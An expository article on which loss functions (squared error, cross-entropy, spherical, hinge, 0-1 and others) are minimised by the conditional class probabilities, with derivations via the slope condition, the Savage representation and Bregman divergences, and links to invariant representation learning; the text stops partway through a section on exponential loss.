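# Which losses return the conditional class probabilities, and why this matters for learning invariant predictors

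## What does it mean for a loss to return the conditional class probabilities?

A classifier assigns an input, such as a chest X-ray, to one of several classes, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The true class of an input is its label. A probabilistic classifier instead outputs a probability for every class, such as 0.75 for pneumonia and 0.25 for no pneumonia. Most neural networks that classify images work this way, because their final step, the softmax function, converts a list of raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, distinguish classification, where the user only needs to know whether the probability of a class exceeds some cut-off, from class probability estimation, where the user wants the probability itself. For example, a doctor needs the probability of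 pneumonia if she orders a cheap second test at 10% and starts a risky treatment only at 90%.

Let X be the input, Y the label and 1, ..., K the classes. The conditional class probabilities at an input x, often called posterior class probabilities, are the K numbers P(Y = k | X = x), the share of each class among all cases with that input. *On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities* (Miller, Goodman and Smyth, 1993) gives the example of 100 patients with the same symptom, 90 of whom have the disease, so the probability of disease given the symptom is 0.9. Knowing only the symptom, we can give this probability but can't tell whether a particular patient has the disease.

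Training data contain labels, such as sick or healthy (coded 1 or 0), rather than the conditional class probabilities. A loss function ℓ(q, y) scores a reported probability vector q against the label y that occurred, and lower is better. With two classes, squared error (which forecasters call the Brier score) is (y − q)², where q is now the reported probability of class 1. Cross-entropy, or log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the class that occurred. Minimising it is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation, as *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) explains. The population risk of a classifier is its expected loss under the true distribution of inputs and labels. This is an idealisation, since a real model trains on a finite sample.

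A loss returns the conditional class probabilities when the classifier with the lowest population risk outputs exactly those probabilities. It is not obvious that any loss should do this, because every label is 0 or 1 and an output of 0.75 never matches a label.

### One problem for each value of the representation

In many models the final classifier never sees the raw input. It sees a representation φ(x), some function of the input. In a deep network φ might be all the layers except the last; in a toy example it might be the colour of an image and nothing else. Setting φ(x) = x recovers the ordinary case. Write h for the classifier on top, which turns each value r of the representation into a probability vector h(r). If φ takes finitely many values, the population risk is

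R(h) = Σᵣ P(φ(X) = r) · [ Σₖ P(Y = k | φ(X) = r) · ℓ(h(r), k) ].

The outer sum runs over the values of the representation and the inner sum over the classes. The vector h(r) appears in one term of the outer sum and in no other. If h may be any function at all, then choosing h(r) for one value of r leaves every other choice open, and the way to minimise the whole sum is to minimise each bracket by itself. The weight P(φ(X) = r) scales the bracket without moving its minimum. (For a continuous representation an integral replaces the outer sum and the argument is the same.)

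Suppose we add a hundred patients without the symptom to the hundred with it, and five of the added patients have the disease. The best prediction for the added group does not depend on what h predicts for the patients with the symptom. This independence can fail if the model is restricted. In a straight-line fit, for instance, changing the slope changes the prediction at nearly every input.

So the question about functions reduces to one about a single probability vector. Let p be the true class probabilities at some value of the representation and q the reported ones. We minimise the expected loss Σₖ pₖ ℓ(q, k) over q.

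### The minimiser for squared error and for cross-entropy

With two classes, let p and q be the true and reported probabilities of class 1. The expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Multiplying out both sides confirms the identity. The term p(1 − p) does not involve q, and (q − p)² is zero at q = p and positive everywhere else, so the true probability is the only minimiser. Buja and colleagues warn against treating (q − p)² as the whole expected loss. No report can remove the remaining p(1 − p), because the label is random. Averaged over all values of the representation, this term gives the Bayes risk, the lowest population risk any classifier on that representation can reach.

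For cross-entropy the expected loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), and its derivative with respect to q is

(q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so the derivative is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The expected loss therefore falls until q = p and rises afterwards. When p is 0 or 1, the minimum is at that end of the interval, so q = p there too.

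Here are both losses at p = 0.75, with natural logarithms.

| Reported q | Expected squared error | Expected cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.2100 | 0.612 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.562 |
| 0.90 | 0.2100 | 0.655 |
| 1.00 | 0.2500 | infinite |

If the true probability of a class is 0.75, reports of 0.60 and 0.90 have the same expected squared error. Expected cross-entropy is higher for 0.90 than for 0.60, and it is infinite for a report of 1, because one case in four belongs to the class that received probability zero. Both expected losses are lowest when the report is 0.75.

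With K classes, p and q become vectors. Squared error now adds up the squared differences between q and the vector that has a 1 in the place of the true class and 0 elsewhere. Its expected value is

Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ)² + 1 − Σₖ pₖ²,

and again only the first sum depends on q. (For K = 2 this is twice the two-class formula, because it counts the same error once for each class. The minimiser does not change.)

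The expected cross-entropy splits in the same way:

Σₖ pₖ log(1/qₖ) = Σₖ pₖ log(1/pₖ) + Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ).

The first sum on the right is the entropy of p, which does not depend on q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q, which is never negative. This follows from the inequality log t ≤ t − 1, which holds with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = qₖ/pₖ for every class with pₖ > 0 shows that the divergence is at least 1 minus the sum of those qₖ, and that sum is at most 1. The divergence is zero only if qₖ = pₖ for each of these classes, which leaves no probability for the others. So q = p is again the only minimiser.

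To minimise the expected value of a loss that returns the conditional class probabilities, a model must report the correct probability for every class, not only the most likely one. Suppose the true probabilities are p = (0.75, 0.15, 0.10) and a model reports (0.75, 0.05, 0.20). Its probability for the first class is correct, but its expected squared error is 0.425, compared with 0.405 for reporting p, and its expected cross-entropy is 0.826, compared with 0.731.

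### The Bayesian optimality property

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, turn this behaviour into a definition. They study models that train on data from some sources and then run on data from another, and they need to know what the best classifier on a given representation looks like. Their loss ℓ takes a probability vector over K classes and a class, and gives a non-negative number. Consider every function h from values of φ to probability vectors, and minimise E[ℓ(h(φ(X)), Y)] over all of them. The loss has the φ-Bayesian optimality property if the optimal solution ĥ satisfies

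ĥ(r)ₖ = P(Y = k | φ(X) = r)

for every class k and every r in the support of φ(X), which is roughly the set of values that the representation takes. They give squared error and cross-entropy as examples. Each condition in the definition matters.

The output has to be a probability vector because it must equal the vector of conditional class probabilities. Exponential loss, which boosting algorithms use, takes an unrestricted score instead. According to Buja and colleagues, its best score is half the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). At p = 0.75 the score is about 0.55, which is not a probability even though it lies between 0 and 1. Recovering 0.75 takes the extra step of applying a fixed formula to the score.

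In the definition, the classifier h may be any function, so a loss is not judged by the limits of a particular model family. Miller and colleagues refer to a "sufficiently powerful" model and illustrate the idea with six data points at three distinct inputs. Squared error pulls the fitted curve towards the average label at each input. A parabola can pass through any three such averages, but a straight line usually cannot, so it fails to return the conditional averages because the model family is too small. Applying the property to a real network therefore requires an assumption about the model family. Wu and colleagues require a family of classifiers large enough to contain the conditional probabilities for every representation under study. Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, make a similar assumption, which they call "weak realizability".

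Equality holds only on the support because the classifier's output at a value that φ never takes does not affect the risk. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives a thought experiment in which nearly all the training photographs show cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. If φ records only the background, and no training photograph shows a beach, then minimising the risk does not determine the output for a cow on a beach.

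Continuous representations leave a smaller technical gap. Changing h on a set of probability zero, such as a single point, doesn't change the risk, so the minimiser equals the conditional probabilities only almost everywhere. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) closes the gap by assuming that the input density is positive and that both the classifier and the true probabilities vary smoothly with the input. The paper needs these assumptions because it later differentiates the optimal classifier, which requires more than agreement almost everywhere. Read literally, the definition above also needs a condition like this.

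### Why the minimiser has to be unique

The definition requires the true probabilities to be the only optimal solution. Requiring them only to be among the optimal solutions would be much weaker, as misclassification loss (also called 0-1 loss) shows. This loss is 1 if the class the model favours is wrong and 0 if it is right. With two classes and p = 0.75, every report q above 0.5 favours class 1 and is wrong a quarter of the time, so the expected loss is 0.25 whether q is 0.51, 0.75 or 0.99. The true probability minimises the loss, but so does every other report above 0.5, and knowing a minimiser tells us only that p is at least one half. A loss that ignored the report altogether would also meet the weaker requirement, since every report would be optimal.

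In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Higher scores are better in their convention, so a loss is a score with its sign flipped. Squared error and cross-entropy are strictly proper, while misclassification loss is proper but not strictly proper. The Bayesian optimality property is strict propriety applied at each value of the representation. Miller and colleagues called essentially the same requirement "P-admissibility" in 1993, and many losses besides squared error and cross-entropy meet it.

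Uniqueness also determines how much a representation has to preserve. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) compares two inputs whose probabilities of class 1 are 0.55 and 0.95. Under misclassification loss, the optimal decision is class 1 for both, so a representation can merge them and still support an optimal classifier. Under cross-entropy, the optimal predictions differ, so merging them raises the lowest achievable risk.

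### Probabilities given the input and probabilities given the representation

The property concerns P(Y = k | φ(X) = r), and this can differ a good deal from P(Y = k | X = x). An experiment with coloured handwritten digits makes the point. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced it, and Wu and colleagues worked out the probabilities. The label is 1 for the digits 5 to 9 and 0 for the digits 0 to 4, except that a random quarter of the labels are flipped. The colour then matches the label 90% of the time, with green for 1 and red for 0. For a green 7:

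- given both the digit and the colour, the probability of label 1 is 27/28, or about 0.96;
- given the colour alone it is 0.9, and given the digit alone it is 0.75.

All three numbers are correct. Cross-entropy and squared error both return the one for the chosen φ. The probability given a coarse representation is the average of the finer probabilities over the inputs that the representation merges. Among green images, 70% show a high digit and have probability 27/28, and 30% show a low digit and have probability 3/4, which averages to 0.9. The Bayes risk also depends on φ. Under squared error, it is 0.1875 for the digit alone, 0.09 for the colour alone and about 0.080 for both. On this data, the colour alone predicts better than the digit alone under every strictly proper loss.

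This matters once the data come from several environments, meaning several distributions over the same kinds of inputs and labels. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) gives the example of diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays taken at different hospitals, each with its own imaging protocol. In the digit experiment, a second environment has colours that match the label only 80% of the time. With a loss that returns conditional class probabilities, the best classifier on colour outputs 0.9 for a green image in one environment and 0.8 in the other, while the best classifier on the digit outputs 0.75 for a 7 in both. Comparing the optimal classifiers therefore shows which relationship is stable. Under misclassification loss, the best rule on colour is "green means 1" in both environments, so the comparison doesn't show that the relationship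 between colour and label has changed.

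## Which losses have the property?

Squared error and cross-entropy belong to an infinite family of losses with the Bayesian optimality property. With two classes, choosing a positive weight for every probability between 0 and 1 produces a loss in the family. With K classes, choosing a strictly convex function, one whose graph curves upwards and has no straight stretches, does the same. Apart from some technical conditions, every loss in the family can be produced this way.

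### A condition on two slopes

With two classes, a loss consists of two functions of q, the reported probability of class 1. Let ℓ₁(q) be the loss when class 1 occurs and ℓ₀(q) the loss when class 0 occurs. Buja and colleagues call them partial losses. For squared error, ℓ₁(q) = (1 − q)² and ℓ₀(q) = q². If the true probability of class 1 is p, the expected loss is

p·ℓ₁(q) + (1 − p)·ℓ₀(q).

Suppose that both partial losses are differentiable. If the loss is proper, the expected loss has a minimum at q = p, so its derivative there is zero:

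p·ℓ₁′(p) + (1 − p)·ℓ₀′(p) = 0.

The loss doesn't come with knowledge of the true probability, so this equation has to hold for every p between 0 and 1. It is therefore an equation between two functions. Writing q for the variable and rearranging gives

−ℓ₁′(q) / (1 − q) = ℓ₀′(q) / q.

Call the common value w(q). Then the slopes of the partial losses are

ℓ₁′(q) = −(1 − q)·w(q) and ℓ₀′(q) = q·w(q).

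This slope condition is also sufficient. If we substitute the two slopes into the derivative of the expected loss at an arbitrary q, most terms cancel:

−p(1 − q)·w(q) + (1 − p)q·w(q) = (q − p)·w(q).

When w is positive, this derivative is negative for q below p and positive for q above it, so the true probability is the only minimiser. This still holds if w is zero at isolated points. If w is zero on an interval, the expected loss is flat there, and the loss is proper but not strictly proper. Buja and colleagues trace the condition, in a slightly different form, to work by Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966.

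For squared error the slopes are −2(1 − q) and 2q, so w(q) = 2 everywhere. Buja and colleagues list the weight as 1, because multiplying a loss by a positive constant does not change where its minimum occurs. For cross-entropy the slopes are −1/q and 1/(1 − q), so w(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)). This weight is 4 at q = 0.5 and about 101 at q = 0.01.

The condition also rules out the loss |y − q|ʳ for every power r greater than 1 except r = 2. The slopes of this loss are −r(1 − q)ʳ⁻¹ and rqʳ⁻¹, so the condition requires (1 − q)ʳ⁻² = qʳ⁻² for every q, which holds only for r = 2. For example, raising the error to the fourth power instead of squaring it gives a loss that does not return the class probabilities.

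To build a new loss, we can pick any positive w and integrate. Take w(q) = q(1 − q), which is largest at 0.5 and vanishes at 0 and 1. Then ℓ₀′(q) = q²(1 − q), and integration gives

ℓ₀(q) = q³/3 − q⁴/4 and ℓ₁(q) = (1 − q)³/3 − (1 − q)⁴/4.

This new loss returns the conditional class probabilities. For example, at p = 0.75 its expected value is 0.0186 for a report of 0.75, compared with 0.0211 for 0.60 and 0.0200 for 0.90. Expected squared error is the same for 0.60 and 0.90, but the new loss is lower for 0.90 because its weight is smaller between 0.75 and 0.90 than between 0.60 and 0.75.

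The weight need not be symmetric around 0.5. Choosing w(q) = (1 − q)² gives ℓ₁(q) = (1 − q)⁴/4 and ℓ₀(q) = q²/2 − 2q³/3 + q⁴/4. The expected loss is still minimized only at the true probability, but it is more sensitive to errors among low probabilities than among high ones.

### Every proper loss is a mixture of yes-or-no decisions

The weight w can be understood through the example of a doctor who orders a second test whenever the reported probability of pneumonia exceeds a cut-off c. Suppose a needless test does harm c and missing a case does harm 1 − c, on a scale where the two harms add up to one. If the true probability is p, testing does harm c(1 − p) on average and not testing does harm (1 − c)p. Testing does less harm on average exactly when p is greater than c, so c is the right cut-off for these harms. At c = 0.1, for example, missing a case is nine times as harmful as a needless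 test.

The doctor's loss at a single cut-off is a cost-sensitive 0-1 loss, which can weight the two kinds of error differently. We can add up these losses over all cut-offs, giving each cut-off c a weight w(c). If the patient is healthy, the loss is c at every cut-off below the report q, so the total is the integral of c·w(c) from 0 to q. If the patient is sick, the loss is 1 − c at every cut-off above q, so the total is the integral of (1 − c)·w(c) from q to 1. The slopes of these totals are q·w(q) and −(1 − q)·w(q), which match the slope condition. A proper loss is therefore a weighted mixture of cost-sensitive 0-1 losses, up to a constant for each class and provided the integrals are finite. Buja and colleagues know of no proposed loss for which the integrals are infinite.

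The mixture also explains why an accurate report is optimal. If the report q is higher than p, the doctor makes the wrong choice only at cut-offs c between p and q, where the mistake raises her expected loss by c(1 − p) − (1 − c)p = c − p. The regret, which is the expected loss of a report minus that of the best report, is therefore the integral of (c − p)·w(c) from p to q. (If the report is too low, the integral runs from q to p and c − p becomes p − c.) With w = 2 the integral is (q − p)², the regret for squared error. Suppose that the true probability is 0.75 and the model reports 0.95. A doctor with a cut-off of 0.9 for a risky treatment would then start it, which would raise her expected loss by 0.15. If the model had reported 0.85, she would have correctly waited.

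Misclassification loss puts all its weight on the single cut-off 0.5, so it assigns the same loss to any two reports on the same side of 0.5. Covering this example requires a slightly more general version of the result, in which a single point can carry positive weight. In that version, a loss is strictly proper if and only if every interval between 0 and 1, however short, carries some weight. Gneiting and Raftery prove a version of this theorem, which they credit to a 1989 paper by Schervish.

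### Any number of classes: tangents to a convex function

With K classes there are K partial losses, each a function of a whole probability vector, and a single weight function is no longer enough. A convex function G on the set of probability vectors takes its place. Let eₖ be the vector with 1 in place k and 0 elsewhere, and let ⟨a, b⟩ be the sum of the products of the entries of a and b. The Savage representation, named after the statistician Leonard Savage, is

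ℓ(q, k) = −G(q) − ⟨∇G(q), eₖ − q⟩.

In this formula, the loss for class k is minus the height, at the corner eₖ, of the tangent plane to G at the reported vector q. Where G has a kink and no unique tangent plane, any plane that touches G at q and stays on or below it elsewhere will do. Gneiting and Raftery prove that a loss is proper if and only if it has this form for some convex G, and strictly proper if and only if G is strictly convex. Their result requires the loss to be finite, except that it may be infinite when a class occurs that was given probability zero, as cross-entropy is.

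The proof takes a few lines. Write L(p, q) = Σₖ pₖ ℓ(q, k) for the expected loss of the report q when the true vector is p. Suppose first that ℓ has the form above. Averaging over the classes replaces eₖ by p, so

L(p, q) = −G(q) − ⟨∇G(q), p − q⟩.

L(p, q) is minus the height, at p, of the tangent to G at q. Because G is convex, it lies on or above its tangents, so that height is at most G(p) and L(p, q) is at least −G(p). Reporting q = p reaches this bound, so the loss is proper.

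Conversely, given a proper loss, we can define G(p) = −L(p, p), which is minus the lowest expected loss at p. For a fixed report q, −L(p, q) is linear in p, so its graph is a plane. Because the loss is proper, −L(p, q) ≤ G(p), with equality at p = q, so this plane never rises above G and touches it at q. G has such a plane at every point, so it is convex. The plane's height at the corner eₖ is −ℓ(q, k), which gives the formula.

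Strict convexity makes the minimiser unique. A tangent to a strictly convex function touches it at only one point, so the bound L(p, q) ≥ −G(p) is an equality only when q = p. If G is straight between two vectors a and b, the tangent at their midpoint touches G all the way from a to b. When the truth is a, reporting the midpoint is then as good as reporting a. Misclassification loss has this defect because its G is the largest entry of the vector, which with two classes is a V-shaped function with its corner at 0.5.

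Here are three strictly proper losses with their convex functions, where ‖p‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the vector p.

| Loss | ℓ(q, k) | G(p) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Σⱼ qⱼ² − 2qₖ + 1 | Σⱼ pⱼ² − 1 | Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)² |
| Cross-entropy | −log qₖ | Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ | Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ) |
| Spherical loss | −qₖ/‖q‖ | ‖p‖ | ‖p‖ − ⟨p, q⟩/‖q‖ |

The spherical loss comes from choosing G to be the length of the vector. Its regret is ‖p‖ times one minus the cosine of the angle between the true probabilities p and the report q. For p = (0.75, 0.15, 0.10) and q = (0.75, 0.05, 0.20), the regret is about 0.013. Like the regrets of the other two losses, it is zero only when q = p.

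### Regret is a Bregman divergence

Subtracting the lowest expected loss, −G(p), from L(p, q) gives the regret of any loss in the family:

L(p, q) − L(p, p) = G(p) − G(q) − ⟨∇G(q), p − q⟩.

The right-hand side is the Bregman divergence of G, which is the gap at p between G and its tangent at q. The last column of the table above gives three examples.

With two classes, G is a function of one number. The derivative of the gap with respect to q is (q − p)·G″(q), which the slope condition showed is also (q − p)·w(q). So the weight w is the second derivative of G, and a proper loss penalises errors most where G bends most. Squared error has G(p) = −p(1 − p), with second derivative 2. Cross-entropy has G(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), with second derivative 1/(p(1 − p)).

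A Bregman divergence need not be symmetric. Under cross-entropy, reporting 0.01 when the truth is 0.10 gives a larger regret than reporting 0.10 when the truth is 0.01. Savage showed that with two classes a symmetric regret must be a multiple of (p − q)², so squared error is essentially the only symmetric choice. Some familiar measures of the difference between distributions, such as total variation and Hellinger distance, are not the regret of any proper loss. Both are f-divergences, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the only f-divergence that is the regret of a proper loss, according to Waghmare and Ziegel's (2025) review, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

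If we write the label as the vector eₖ, where k is the class that occurred, its mean given the input is p. Estimating class probabilities is therefore a special case of estimating a conditional mean. By the same formula, the Bregman divergence between eₖ and q is ℓ(q, k) + G(eₖ), and G(eₖ) does not depend on q. So every proper loss with a differentiable G is a Bregman divergence between the label and the prediction, plus a constant that depends only on the class. In 2005 Banerjee, Guo and Wang showed that, for predictions of a general numerical quantity, Bregman divergences are the losses whose best predictor is always the conditional mean.

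Waghmare and Ziegel give the corresponding theorem for probabilities, which others had found earlier. A loss is strictly proper if and only if it returns the conditional distribution of the outcome given the input for every joint distribution of inputs and outcomes.

The regret formula also covers models that can't represent the true probabilities. The population risk equals the Bayes risk plus the average regret, and the Bayes risk doesn't depend on the model. So training with a proper loss brings the model as close to the conditional class probabilities as its family allows, as measured by the average Bregman divergence of that loss. Miller and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 1993. With a proper loss, fitting a straight line to individual labels gives the same line as fitting it to the average label at each input. With a loss without the property, such as the fourth power of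 the error, the two lines can differ.

### A result found several times

The problem first arose in weather forecasting. A forecaster who is paid according to a score may do best by reporting probabilities they don't believe, and a good score should remove that incentive. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier, who proposed squared error for probability forecasts in 1950, as the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Not everyone accepts that he proved the point. Border, in his lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, finds Brier's argument hard to follow and credits Good with proving soon afterwards that the logarithmic score is strictly proper. In 1956 John McCarthy published the general result for finitely many outcomes, though Border notes that he gave no proof.

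Savage came to the question from the theory of personal probability, where the aim is to learn what someone believes. His 1971 paper gave the representation that now carries his name, although he called his version "figurative". *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, by Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), used convex analysis to generalise McCarthy's result to forecasts given as probability densities. In 2005, Gneiting and Raftery gave rigorous versions for finitely many classes and for general outcomes, such as temperatures or whole weather maps. Waghmare and Ziegel build their 2025 review on Gneiting and Raftery's theorem, stating it with −G, which they call the entropy of the loss. The value of this entropy at a given p is the lowest expected loss at that p.

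Meanwhile, neural network researchers had worked out the two-class case again, to find out when a trained network's output could be read as a probability. Hampshire and Pearlmutter (1990), in *Equivalence Proofs for Multi-Layer Perceptron Classifiers and the Bayesian Discriminant Function*, considered losses that depend only on the distance between the output and the 0-or-1 target, so that ℓ₀(q) = f(q) and ℓ₁(q) = f(1 − q) for a single function f. They called such a loss "reasonable" if f′(q) = f′(1 − q)·q/(1 − q), which is the slope condition for a weight that is symmetric around 0.5. They also gave a family of solutions, f′(q) = qʳ(1 − q)ʳ⁻¹. Dividing by q gives the weight [q(1 − q)]ʳ⁻¹, so r = 0 gives cross-entropy, r = 1 squared error, and r = 2 the loss built above from w(q) = q(1 − q). Fifteen years later, Buja and colleagues proposed the same family with separate exponents for q and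 1 − q, which allows asymmetric weights.

Miller, Goodman and Smyth (1991), in *Objective functions for probability estimation*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions without the symmetry assumption. Their 1993 paper allows the target to be any number from 0 to 1, and calls a loss P-admissible if the expected target is the only minimiser of the expected loss. They found that the loss when the target is zero, h(q), determines the loss for every other target up to a term that does not depend on the report q. In the notation used here, h is ℓ₀ and the weight is h′(q)/q. For example, h(q) = q² gives squared error.

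*Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a Posteriori Probabilities* gives simple proofs that squared error and cross-entropy have the property, and tests it in simulations with trained multilayer perceptrons, radial basis function networks and high-order polynomial networks. The networks' outputs were good estimates of the true probabilities.

*Any Reasonable Cost Function Can Be Used for a Posteriori Probability Approximation* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) applies Lindley's 1982 theorem on scoring personal beliefs to trained two-class classifiers. For a broad class of smooth losses, the formula ℓ₀′(q) / (ℓ₀′(q) − ℓ₁′(q)) converts the optimal output q into the class probability. If the slope condition holds, the numerator is q·w(q) and the denominator is w(q), so the formula returns q unchanged. Losses with the Bayesian optimality property are the ones that need no conversion.

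### What the choice of a strictly proper loss changes

With unlimited data and an unrestricted classifier, all strictly proper losses lead to the same predictions. Real models make errors, and strictly proper losses differ in how they penalize them. For small errors the regret is approximately ½·w(p)·(q − p)², so the weight w(p) at the true probability p determines the penalty for an error of a given size. The table shows the regret of an error of 0.01 at two true probabilities, in units of 0.0001. Boosting loss is exponential loss written in terms of probabilities instead of raw scores.

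| Loss | Weight w(q) | Truth 0.50, report 0.51 | Truth 0.01, report 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting loss | ½·[q(1 − q)]^(−3/2) | 2.0 | 124 |
| Cross-entropy | 1/(q(1 − q)) | 2.0 | 31 |
| Squared error | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Loss built from w = q(1 − q) | q(1 − q) | 0.12 | 0.008 |

Squared error penalizes an error of 0.01 in the predicted probability equally everywhere, while cross-entropy penalizes predicting 0.02 when the true probability is 0.01 about 16 times as much as predicting 0.51 when it is 0.5. Whether this is desirable depends on how the predictions are used. Raising the risk of a disease from 1% to 2% doubles the expected number of cases, while the difference between 50% and 51% rarely matters. But precision near zero doesn't help a user who acts only on whether the probability is above 0.5.

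A label that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has variance q(1 − q), and the cross-entropy weight is one divided by this variance. Cross-entropy therefore counts an error more heavily where labels vary less. Buja and colleagues point out that squared error amounts to assuming the same variance everywhere, while boosting loss treats labels as more precise than they are when q is near 0 or 1.

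The weight near 0 and 1 also determines how large the loss from a confident mistake can be. As q approaches 1, ℓ₀ stays bounded if the total weight near 1 is finite and grows without limit otherwise. When class 0 occurs after a report of 0.999 for class 1, squared error is just under 1, cross-entropy is 6.9 and boosting loss is about 32. A single mislabelled training example can therefore dominate the average under cross-entropy or boosting loss, while squared error limits its influence.

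Training by gradient descent also depends on the link, the map between a model's raw score and a probability. With the logistic link, q changes with the raw score at the rate q(1 − q). When class 0 occurs, the slope of the loss with respect to the raw score is q·w(q) multiplied by this rate, which is q for cross-entropy and 2q²(1 − q) for squared error. At q = 0.99, a confident mistake, the slopes are 0.99 and about 0.02. Gradient descent therefore corrects the mistake quickly with cross-entropy but barely moves the score with squared error, even though both losses have their minimum in the same place.

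Two strictly proper losses can rank two imperfect models differently. Suppose the true probability is 0.10, and one model reports 0.01 and another 0.21. The model reporting 0.01 has the lower regret under squared error (0.0081 versus 0.0121) but the higher regret under cross-entropy (0.144 versus 0.043). More data would not change this, because these are already expected values. Waghmare and Ziegel regard such differences as unavoidable and advise choosing the loss to fit the application.

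A proper loss can concentrate its weight around the cut-off that matters, which Buja and colleagues call tailoring. They show that an earlier method by Hand and Vinciotti, which gives extra weight in logistic regression to cases near the cut-off, amounts to minimising a proper loss of this kind. They expect tailoring to help most with linear models, which often can't fit the probabilities well everywhere at once, and less with flexible models. They think boosting, which uses very flexible models, succeeds "not because but in spite of its loss function".

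With three or more classes, cross-entropy is also the only differentiable proper loss whose value depends solely on the probability the model gave to the class that occurred. If class 1 occurs, the predictions (0.75, 0.15, 0.10) and (0.75, 0.05, 0.20) both have a cross-entropy of 0.288, but their squared errors are 0.095 and 0.105, because squared error also depends on how the model divided the remaining 0.25 between the other two classes.

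With three or more classes, cross-entropy is the only differentiable loss, up to scaling and added constants, that has the property and depends only on the probability assigned to the observed class. Such a loss has the form ℓ(q, k) = sₖ(qₖ). If its expected value is lowest at the true probabilities p, then moving a small amount of probability from one class to another cannot lower it there. This requires pₖ·sₖ′(pₖ) to have the same value for every class k. If p₁ stays fixed while p₂ varies and p₃ changes to keep the sum at one, the value for class 1 stays the same, so p₂·s₂′(p₂) cannot depend on p₂. The same argument works for every class. Hence sₖ′(x) = −a/x for a positive constant a, and sₖ(x) is −a·log x plus a constant. The argument fails with two classes because fixing p₁ also fixes p₂. Every two-class loss depends only on the probability of the observed class, since that probability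 determines the other.

Bernardo, who proved a version of this theorem for probability densities in 1979, thought that a forecast should be judged only by the probability it gave to what happened. Gneiting and Raftery consider this debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that give credit for near misses. For a patient with severe pneumonia, a forecast of "healthy" is a worse error than a forecast of "moderate". Cross-entropy and squared error don't reflect this difference because they treat the classes as interchangeable. An asymmetric choice of G can reflect it and is equally proper.

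## When does minimising a loss return something else?

Many common losses are not strictly proper, including those used in support vector machines, boosting and many image classifiers. Their minimisers differ from the conditional class probabilities. In the earlier example, 90% of patients with a symptom have the disease, so p = 0.9 and a strictly proper loss returns 0.9. Other losses return values such as 1, 0.86, 0.69, 2.20 or 1.10. We can calculate p from some of these numbers, but from others we can tell only that p is above one half.

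### Losses that return only the likelier class

Recall that 0-1 loss is proper but not strictly proper, since at p = 0.9 every report above 0.5 has the same expected loss.

Absolute error, |y − q|, is not even proper. Its expected value is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p − (2p − 1)q,

which is a straight line in q. At p = 0.9 the line falls from 0.9 at q = 0 to 0.1 at q = 1, so the best report is 1. Reporting the true probability has an expected loss of 0.18. For any p above one half the best report is 1, and for any p below one half it is 0. Buja and colleagues point out that absolute error and 0-1 loss have the same lowest expected loss, the smaller of p and 1 − p, although an honest report generally reaches it only under 0-1 loss. With K classes, the absolute errors add up to 2(1 − qₖ) when class k occurs. The best report therefore gives probability 1 to the most likely class, even if its true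 probability is only 0.4.

Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys), where s is a raw score and the label y is now 1 or −1. For scores between −1 and 1, the expected loss is 1 − (2p − 1)s. At p = 0.9 it falls to 0.2 at s = 1 and then rises, so the best score is 1. The best score is also 1 at p = 0.6. Between −1 and 1, the hinge loss is twice the absolute error of the report q = (1 + s)/2, which is why minimising either loss returns only the more probable class.

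Losses of this kind share a property that Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, call symmetry. If z = ys, a loss ℓ(z) is symmetric when ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is a constant C. The expected loss is then

p·ℓ(s) + (1 − p)·(C − ℓ(s)) = (2p − 1)·ℓ(s) + (1 − p)·C.

If a loss is symmetric, meaning that ℓ(s) + ℓ(−s) is constant, then its expected value when the positive class has probability p is (2p − 1)ℓ(s) plus a term that doesn't depend on s. The sign of 2p − 1 determines whether we want ℓ(s) to be small or large, and its magnitude doesn't affect which score is best. The minimiser therefore depends only on which class is more likely. The 0-1 loss is symmetric, and the hinge loss is symmetric for scores between −1 and 1.

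Symmetric losses have an advantage when labels are unreliable. Suppose a random fifth of the labels are wrong. At p = 0.9, the probability that the recorded label is 1 falls to 0.74, but it stays above one half, so the best score under a symmetric loss does not change. The 2019 paper extends this to more complicated label errors and to two other performance measures, the balanced error rate and the area under the ROC curve. In its experiments with corrupted labels, symmetric losses clearly outperformed many well-known alternatives. However, we cannot learn from such a classifier how confident to be, which matters if, for example, a doctor should take over the uncertain cases.

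### Losses that distort the probability reversibly

Other losses return a number that differs from p but still determines it. Logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−ys)), is cross-entropy written for a raw score. Its best score is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.20 at p = 0.9. Exponential loss is e^(−ys), and its expected value is

p·e^(−s) + (1 − p)·e^s.

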